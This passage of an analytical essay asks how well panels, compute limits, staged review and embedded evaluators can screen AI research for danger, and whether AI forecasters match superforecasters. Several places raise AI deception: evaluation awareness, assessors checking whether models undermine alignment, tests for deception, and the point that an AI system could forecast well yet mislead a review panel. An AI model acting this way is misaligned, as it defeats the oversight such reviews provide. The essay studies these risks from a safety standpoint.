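These figures measure skill at predicting success or citations, not danger, and they are very uncertain even as measures of that skill. Given the panel's margin of error alone, d could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

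Another rough check uses the estimated correlation of 0.19 between grant scores and citations across all proposals. If "dangerous" meant being in the top thousandth for citations, the grant scores of dangerous projects would average about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest. Doubling the correlation, because citations are a poor measure of importance, would raise that to about 1.3.

A d between 0 and 1 therefore seems the most natural reading for proposals that are hard to tell apart. A real set of proposals would also include many that are easy to judge. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 are so plainly harmless that a clerk could set them aside without error, and that specialists with a d of 1 read the other 2,000. The specialists would have to flag about 1,220 proposals to catch nine of the 10 dangerous ones, compared with 6,110 before.

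The clerk and the specialists together would be right about 95% of random pairs, but most of that accuracy comes from the clerk. More than 99% of the flagged proposals would still be harmless, and the specialists would be no better than before at judging the difficult ones.

### When danger is more or less common

A flag multiplies the odds that a project is dangerous by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. If d is 1 and reviewers flag 5% of harmless projects, they flag 26% of dangerous ones, so the multiplier is 0.26 / 0.05, or about 5. Precision, the share of flagged projects that are dangerous, therefore depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are. The table gives precision at the same 5% false positive rate.

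| Base rate | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 59% | 67% |

Making dangerous projects ten times more common raises precision more than increasing d from 1 to 3 does. The National Research Council reached the same conclusion about polygraphs. In one of its examples, a person who failed the test had an 81% chance of lying if half the people tested were lying, but a 0.4% chance if only one in 1,000 was.

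The base rate is the number AI reviewers know least about. In the chain of judgments, halving the invented figures put it at about one project in 27,000, and doubling them put it at nearly one in 100. With a d of 1, the precision of a flag would then be anywhere from 0.02% to 5%.

### When to act on a flag

Doctors have a more exact version of the rule that a panel should act when the expected harm averted exceeds the cost. Pauker and Kassirer developed it, and *The threshold model revisited* sets it out. Treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm C to one who doesn't, so a doctor should treat when

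p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

where p is the probability of disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting cases. A doctor may treat suspected malaria when it isn't very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

For research, B is the harm averted by stopping a dangerous project and C is the value lost by stopping a harmless one. If B is 100 times C, the panel should ban a project only when its probability of being dangerous is above 1/101, or about 1%. In the example with a d of 1, flagged projects have a 0.5% probability of being dangerous. Banning all of them would avert harm equal to the value of about 260 projects but lose the value of 500.

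Investigating flagged projects loses less value than banning them. Suppose an investigation uses up 2% of a project's value, and leads the panel to stop 80% of the dangerous projects it examines and 5% of the harmless ones. Investigating the same 500 or so flagged projects would avert harm equal to the value of about 208 projects. It would lose the value of about 35 projects, 10 through the investigations themselves and 25 through stopping harmless projects by mistake.

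*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how the availability of a test splits the single threshold for treatment into two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between, where the result could change the decision. With the invented figures, a panel should let a project through if its probability of danger is below about 0.09%, investigate it up to about 4.4%, and ban it outright above that. The flagged projects, at 0.5%, fall in the middle range, and the unflagged ones, at 0.08%, fall just below it.

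This works only if the second review adds information. Stopping 80% of dangerous projects and only 5% of harmless ones takes a d of about 2.5, well above what people seem to achieve by reading plans. Another panel with a d of 1, reading the same pages, would have to stop 44% of harmless projects to stop 80% of dangerous ones, and would do more damage than it prevented. It could prevent slightly more damage than it caused by stopping only the projects it rated most dangerous, assuming it didn't repeat the first panel's mistakes.

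Without a second look, banning everything the reviewers flag is worthwhile if the harm averted is more than about 190 times a project's value. A good second look raises that threshold to about 900 times, because investigating first saves most of the harmless projects.

Once the harm reaches about 1,280 times a project's value, again without a second look, the rule bans the unflagged projects too, because a 0.08% chance of so much harm outweighs the value of the research. The panel should then stop all 10,000 projects, whatever it thinks of each one. With a d of 1, the reviewers' flags decide what to ban only if the harm is between about 190 and 1,280 times a project's value. With a d of 2, that range widens to between about 80 and 2,600. Many people who worry about AI think the possible harm is far above either range.

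### The objection from tiny probabilities

If a big enough harm can justify stopping 10,000 projects to prevent 10 dangerous ones, an even bigger harm would seem to justify stopping almost any project, because nobody can prove that even a program for sorting photos has no chance of contributing to human extinction.

Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger threatens astronomical harm unless the victim hands over money. The victim hardly believes the threat, but the harm is so large that paying still has the higher expected value. Bostrom's work on human extinction involves numbers of this size. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) recounts his estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. On that assumption,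 reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts that the mugging objection is reasonable in general, but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because leading scientists give probabilities of an AI disaster that are far from tiny.

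That reply works for AI as a whole, but not for a single proposal. Suppose AI research has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and one project in 100,000 would be responsible. The average project then has a one-in-a-million chance of being responsible for a catastrophe. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, the average AI project would be ten times too dangerous, and so would most projects that reviewers had examined and cleared.

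However, Price's principle is about taking a risk seriously, which need not mean a ban. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. By the same reasoning, a second look at a proposal can tolerate more false alarms than a ban can.

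*Exceeding Expectations* replaces the rule of maximising expected value with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing that well or better, and for at least one level a higher chance. A rational person must avoid dominated options but may choose freely among the rest. Because people are already very uncertain about how well things will go, this rule agrees with expected value in many ordinary decisions. But it neither requires nor forbids acting on a sufficiently small chance of an enormous harm, so two panels could follow it and still disagree about a ban.

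One could also try to calculate that a project's risk is too small to bother with. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The trouble is that the argument behind such a number may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an estimate is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the reasoning. The full probability is

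P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If a reviewer calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and the risk is actually one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. Reviewers of AI research have no theory as well tested as particle physics to rely on, so they can hardly ever certify a risk as negligible. This makes the objection harder to answer, because no project could get its probability of harm low enough to offset a sufficiently vast harm.

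I think the more useful reply is that bans also carry a tiny chance of vast harm. A project that a panel stops might have led to a vaccine or a way of controlling AI. When there is no evidence that either allowing a project or banning it would cause vast harm, multiplying both chances by 10⁵² doesn't help anyone choose.

So the objection works against a panel that would ban a project over any imaginable disaster, but not against one that asks for some evidence that a project is riskier than average, or that responds to a remote risk with an inexpensive measure. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) takes the latter approach to the speculative risk that a theory deeper than quantum mechanics might greatly improve computing and machine learning. It denies that every new hypothesis about risk should paralyse people, but argues that even a credence a thousand times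 lower could justify funding research on the question, unless worries about Pascal's mugging require discounting the risk very heavily.

If the harm is so large that the answer is the same for every project, the choice is whether to restrict the whole field, which reviewing individual projects won't settle. That choice depends on values as well as evidence. The National Research Council thought that elected officials or their appointees should make such trade-offs even when the subject was polygraphs.

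### Screening 52,000 preprints

Biologists now have an example of screening on this scale. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with 52,713 papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and techniques, which left 2,361 papers. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the most recent 1,000 of these three times on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more harmful, and flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 out of 5 on any criterion.

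The model flagged 232 preprints. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, running it on all of them would flag about 550, or 1% of all the preprints. That is roughly 27 times the share that the Nature journals had flagged years earlier, though the model was used to find relevant content and the journals were checking for possible misuse.

Nobody knows how many of the 232 are dangerous, because the team had no later outcomes to compare them with and no large-scale check by human experts. The team also scored 500 preprints that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random papers from another server, and both sets averaged close to zero. This shows that the method can identify a paper's subject, but not that it can tell a dangerous study of a virus from a useful one. One flagged paper was about how a bat coronavirus evades the immune system, research that Sharma and colleagues describe as having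 a legitimate public health goal.

The scores were also unstable. When GPT-4.1 scored the same paper again, agreement with its earlier scores, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. A second model gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags could depend heavily on which model a panel used.

If one preprint in 1,000 were dangerous and the screen caught them all, fewer than a tenth of its 550 flags would be correct. Sharma and colleagues say that flagged papers aren't necessarily dangerous, and suggest that committees use such tools to decide which papers experts should read first.

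### The reading load

Models may have to do the first reading because there are so many papers. arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Only some of these concern AI, since arXiv also takes papers in physics, mathematics and other subjects, but it receives nothing from projects that companies keep secret.

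If one specialist spent nine minutes on each paper, as Wen and colleagues' experts did on each pair of ideas, reading a month's submissions would take about 6,400 hours, or 40 people working full time. Having five specialists read each paper would take 200 people. If they flagged 5% of the papers and someone spent a day investigating each of those, the investigations would occupy about another hundred people.

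arXiv's moderators currently check whether a paper belongs on the server, not whether it is dangerous. A volunteer usually just glances at the title and abstract, and a small fraction of papers are put on hold, according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). Even so, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

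The number of papers in September was nearly double that of two years earlier, and Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools. Sigurðsson expects many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about. If the number of papers doubles and the number of dangerous ones stays the same, the base rate and the precision of a flag both halve, and the amount of reading doubles.

### Wording that passes

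In the model, a proposal's wording doesn't change in response to the review, but applicants will learn what gets flagged. Sharma and colleagues concede that a keyword search misses relevant work that uses different words. Wen and colleagues found that human experts often favoured the more mathematically complex of two ideas even when it didn't work. An applicant who knew this could make a risky method look unpromising by describing it plainly.

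If careful wording lowers the suspicion scores of dangerous proposals by half a standard deviation, a panel with a d of 1 drops to a d of 0.5. At the same threshold, it then catches one dangerous project in eight instead of one in four.

Most of the people rewording their proposals would have harmless projects, though. Nearly all flags are false alarms, so these researchers have good reason to avoid them. If all scores fall by the same amount, d stays the same and the panel only has to lower its threshold. Researchers who don't realise that their work is dangerous, like the Australians who altered mousepox, have no special reason to disguise it. Deliberate concealment matters most when the applicant understands the danger better than the panel does, which is likely at a leading AI company.

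Keeping the criteria secret would make them harder to evade. The National Research Council noted that a polygraph deters people more when they are unsure how strict it is. But researchers would find it hard to plan their work under secret rules or appeal a decision. A panel that explains its refusals will also gradually reveal its criteria anyway.

### Danger from combinations

Another assumption in the model is that each project is either dangerous or harmless by itself. Sharma and colleagues worry about a sequence in which a preprint contains a technical detail, a language model explains it to somebody with little training, and a commercial laboratory supplies the DNA. Their screen covers only the first step. In AI, a planning method, a tool for running programs and a cheaper way to train models might each be unremarkable until a developer combines them in one system.

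Checking every combination of projects is infeasible, because 10,000 projects form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Even if only one pair in five million were dangerous, there would be 10 dangerous pairs, which equals the number of dangerous projects in the original example.

Better reviewers don't solve this. Suppose five of the 10 dangerous projects are dangerous only in combination and look just like harmless ones when read separately. A panel with a d of 3 on the other five, using the threshold that should catch nine out of 10, would catch most of those five and almost none of the rest, for a total of fewer than five.

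If a panel waits to examine whichever project completes a combination, the other parts may already be public by then. Stopping that last project would help only if nobody else could supply the missing part. If four teams were working on that part, the panel would have to recognise and stop all four.

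## Review designs that need less foresight

A panel that reads proposals has to predict a great deal from a few pages. Other designs need less prediction because they either apply a fixed rule or postpone the decision until there is a model to test.

| Design | What somebody still has to predict | Evidence at the time of the decision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of proposals | Every step from plan to harm | A written plan | Most predictions are poor |
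| Ban on a category of work | Which kinds of work are dangerous | A description of the project | Danger outside the category |
| Limit on computing power | How much computing a dangerous model needs | The planned size of the run | Better methods need less computing |
| Staged review | Whether the next, larger model will be dangerous | Tests of a smaller model | Abilities that appear late |
| Review of finished systems | What people will do with the model | Tests of the model itself | The method already exists |

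### Rules by category or computing power

Under a category rule, officials only have to decide whether a project is a listed kind of work. How much foresight this saves depends on how the category is defined. Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a US bill that would ban, among other things, systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. To apply that definition to a planned system, officials would have to predict its abilities, which is the original problem. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. The pause would require very little foresight, but it would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and the agency would still have to work out how to review models.

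Definitions based on activities, like the four kinds of research in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, are easier to apply to a plan, but they miss any activity that nobody thought to list. Rules based on company size are easier still to apply. A draft US bill from June 2026 covers developers with revenues above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Checking revenue takes no technical judgment, but the rule would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet.

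Officials can also measure computing power without understanding the research. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defined a covered data centre as one with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a site would take under three hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A site a tenth as large would fall outside the definition but reach the same limit in 28 hours, so a rule about the size of data centres can't replace a rule about the size of training runs.

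Better methods gradually wear down any fixed limit. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar gives Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency improves by 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, so the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.5. If g is the yearly improvement in orders of magnitude, the time until a run just below the treaty's approval threshold of 10²² operations can match one at its limit of 10²⁴ is

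years = (24 − 22) / g

which gives about three years at the fast end of Epoch AI's range and nine and a half at the slow end.

A regulator could compensate by lowering the limit every year. This requires forecasting the general trend, which is easier than picking out the project that will cause the next improvement, but forecasters disagree even about the trend. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. At those rates the gap would take 10 to 22 years to close, so a regulator who trusted these forecasts might lower the limit much too slowly.

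The past trend may also be a poor guide to progress under a limit. A limit would reduce the benefit of methods that mainly help large models, but it would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that suit small budgets. Nobody has data on which effect would be larger.

### Approving one step at a time

Under staged review, a panel approves a small training run and tests the resulting model before deciding whether to approve a larger one. The panel therefore only has to predict the results of the next run.

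In an invented example, a company wants to train models to notice and correct their own mistakes in long programming tasks. The panel worries that this will also help with hacking, so it approves a run with a thousandth of the planned computing, then a hundredth, then a tenth. After each run, testers measure how often the model completes a single step of a simulated attack. From that rate they calculate its chance of completing all 20 steps, assuming that one failure ends the attempt.

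| Computing used | Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of the full run | 80% | 1% |
| 1/100 | 88% | 8% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 22% |
| Full run | 96% | 41% |

The panel has decided in advance not to approve any model likely to complete the attack more than 30% of the time. By the end of the second run, a tenfold increase in computing has cut the failure rate per step by two-fifths, from 20% to 12%. If that continues, the third model will complete about 22% of attacks and the fourth, full-size model about 41%. The panel can approve the third run and warn the company that it will probably refuse the fourth.

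Testers who only counted completed attacks would learn much less. In ten attempts, the first model would have an 89% chance of never succeeding and the second a 45% chance. Measuring single steps is better but still needs many trials. If testers measure 200 steps, the second model's success rate per step has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so its true chance of completing the attack could be from 3% to 21%.

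The three smaller runs together use about 11% as much computing as the full one, a small addition for a company that would have run pilots anyway. Tenfold steps also seem about right. If data and model size grow together, ten times the computing trains a model about three times larger, which is within the tenfold range of sizes over which Lourie and colleagues' careful predictions held up. But they were predicting training error, which changes more regularly with scale than abilities do.

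Early tests can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test, or one that depends on tools and further training added later. They can also underestimate a method whose gain grows with scale, because the trend across two small runs may be too flat. A panel could allow for this by leaving a wide margin below its limit, but that would also stop more harmless projects.

No one seems to have trialled staged review for dangerous abilities. The nearest evidence is Foster and colleagues' finding that a few minutes of pilot experiments improved predictions more than further reading probably would. Evaluators have also argued for testing models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving outsiders only the final version, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally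 for months, and much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures. The paper also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a problem. Earlier testing helps with late access but may not help with evaluation awareness. Apollo Research sells evaluation services and wants more access, so it has an interest in the argument.

### Judging systems instead of plans

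Developers' own safety frameworks mostly rely on testing models rather than judging research plans. Developers name abilities in advance and commit to extra precautions when a model reaches them, so a reviewer can test for an ability without needing to know which methods produced it. This solves the problem of methods that look harmless separately but produce a dangerous ability together.

Some thresholds still require prediction. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop with 20 specialists. A developer crosses the first when doing without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so someone has to estimate the result. The second is crossed when AI agents could rapidly improve AI systems until those systems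 could cause tens of millions of deaths, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. This also has to be estimated, because nobody could safely test it directly.

Thresholds also need a forecast of timing. Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that starts when a test comes back positive will be late. The biologists who expected AI to match expert virologists after 2030 made that forecast when AI had probably already done so, and a developer relying on it would have started preparing far too late.

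Several American proposals would make testing compulsory. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill of 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before certain AI systems are used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous ones. The bill's coverage of use matters if it includes a developer's own use of a model, because a model can speed up AI research without being sold.

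A test requirement also needs a penalty that companies will notice. A 2025 bill would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part in government tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described this as enough to hurt even the largest companies. That was more plausible in 2025 than by September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, or $178 million a day, and the minimum fine would have been about 0.6% of that.

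Companies have begun to let outside assessors work on their premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use to see whether the models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

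OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

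Apollo Research and Transluce will study how models behave, and neither has the job of deciding which research should go ahead. But an assessor who works inside a company for months could see a surprising result long before release. If assessors had the right to examine research as well as models, they could do much of what a proposal panel is meant to do, with better evidence.

The drawback of all these designs is that the knowledge already exists by the time anyone judges it. Refusing to release a model keeps the public from using it, but the people who built it still know how to build it. If 30 people know a method and each independently has a 2% chance of passing it on within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 45%. Staged review has the same weakness once its first pilot succeeds.

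How much this matters depends on whether a dangerous model requires a vast training run. If it does, a leaked method helps only the few organisations that can afford the run, and late review may be good enough. If the method itself makes dangerous models cheap to train, late review will fail, and so will a limit on computing. Foresight would be worth most in this second case, and early pilots might at least give some warning, because a method that makes training much cheaper may show a large gain even at small scale.

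### Pooling, keeping score and betting

Another approach is to keep proposal review and improve the predictions. The simplest way is to average independent estimates, although, as with grant panels, averaging doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts has 55% of the error variance of a single forecast, and the average of a thousand still has just over 50%.

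Adding weak forecasters to a pool can make its forecasts less accurate. In a summer 2026 contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, Wilson found that a pool of the ten best AI bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professionals, while a pool of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

A panel could instead give more weight to members with good records. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But the score works badly for rare events. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, forecasters who correctly say 2% have worse scores than those who say 0%. Even after 49 years without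 a catastrophe and one year with one, their total scores differ little, at 0.98 and 1.00. Panels would have to score their members on more common events, such as whether pilot experiments succeed, and hope that this skill carries over to predicting danger.

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be accurate. Traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if a method still beats the standard one at ten times its original scale, and a price of 30 cents would imply a chance of roughly 30%. But a review panel wants to know what a project would do if it went ahead, which calls for a conditional market. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that these markets have to refund everybody when the condition isn't met, and that their prices can mislead about causes. If a panel approved worrying projects only when it had private evidence that they were safe, traders would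 expect approved projects to turn out well, and the panel would learn little about the method from the price. Competitors could also use public prices to see which methods looked most powerful.

### Whether AI systems match superforecasters

AI forecasters would solve the cost problem. As Alexander notes, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, which rules out using one for 10,000 proposals. Whether AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters has been in dispute since the summer.

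Much of the argument is about ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute asks 500 questions about future events, half drawn from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. Extending the trend, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

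In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced rough parity between AI models and superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't prove equality, since a small real difference could also produce them.

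Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute itself says grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objected that many questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, test access to data more than judgment. It suspected that some systems had copied market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

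In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster says that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

The copying objection seems the strongest to me. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given. None reliably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters' median. If nobody can improve on the price, we can't use the market questions to tell who has better judgment.

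The objection about old human forecasts is weaker now, because Metaculus uses a new team of professionals each season. Its bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% range from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, though the four best individuals that season were all human. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so both camps have a financial stake.

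On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are probably about as good as a strong human forecaster. But a review panel's questions are conditional on a project going ahead, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. The panel's questions are also about cause and effect, and about AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. Earlier this summer, the best of these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI solved one in September.

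The institute is using a strategy computer game to study causal forecasts because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Small machine-learning experiments allow similar comparisons, since researchers can train one model with a method and another without it. This makes AI research one of the few subjects where they could check causal forecasts directly.

Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A good score on questions about share prices is not such a reason, because a system could forecast share prices honestly and still mislead a review panel.

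### A test of reviewers

A research group could test fairly quickly how well people predict the effects of a proposed method. Using proposals that nobody has carried out would avoid most of the trouble with hindsight, because their results don't exist yet.

The organisers would collect 400 such proposals from declined grant applications, shelved student projects and early workshop papers without substantial experiments. Each should propose a change to how a general-purpose model learns or works, since including plainly irrelevant projects would make the reviewers look better than they are. An editor would remove names and put the proposals into a common format. Reviewers would then give a probability for each of four outcomes:

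- the method achieves at least half the improvement that the proposal predicts
- its advantage is at least as large with ten times the computing
- it clearly improves at least three out of ten kinds of task that the proposal doesn't mention
- it raises success on a fixed set of hacking exercises by at least five percentage points

Five machine-learning specialists who know the relevant kind of method, five superforecasters and five AI systems would judge each proposal, without discussion. At half an hour per proposal, each human group would need about 1,000 hours in total. The organisers would run the experiments only after that, training models with and without each method. If a run took 65 hours on an H100 chip, the average in Wang and colleagues' collection, one comparison for every proposal would take 52,000 H100 hours. Repeated and larger runs would multiply that several times. If a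 method improves models' hacking ability, the organisers should keep it confidential.

Some hindsight would remain, because reviewers know which general approaches have succeeded since the proposals were written. To limit this, the organisers would compare proposals only with others on the same topic from the same year, and discard judgments from anyone who recognised the idea. They would also add 100 proposals written this year. If reviewers did much worse on the new proposals, hindsight probably helped them with the old ones.

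The baseline would be a formula that uses only facts from a cover sheet, such as the type of method, the size of the pilot and the applicants' past results. The organisers would fit it to four-fifths of the proposals and use it to predict the remaining fifth, then repeat this with each of the other fifths. Suppose 40 of the 400 methods improve tasks that the proposals didn't mention. Giving every proposal a 10% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A well-calibrated panel that gave 40 proposals a 40% chance and the others 6.7% would score 0.08. The formula might also score 0.08, which would suggest that the panel gained no accuracy by reading the full proposals.

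These experiments would not show whether developers adopt a method, and they would miss gains that appear only in very large models. To study adoption, the organisers would need a case-control study of older papers, in which the cases are techniques that leading open-weight models now use.

The organisers should publish their standard for success before they start. I would apply it to the third outcome, the spread to other tasks, because it has the least evidence. To meet it, the specialists' pooled forecasts should beat the formula by more than chance would explain, and should rank a method that spreads above one that doesn't in at least 92% of pairs, which corresponds to a d of 2. With 40 methods that spread and 360 that don't, the margin of error would be about six points. A score near 76%, or a d of 1, would justify using reviewers to choose which proposals need pilot tests, but not to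 ban any. If the specialists scored below about 64%, or failed to beat the formula, a regulator would do better to spend the money on testing models.
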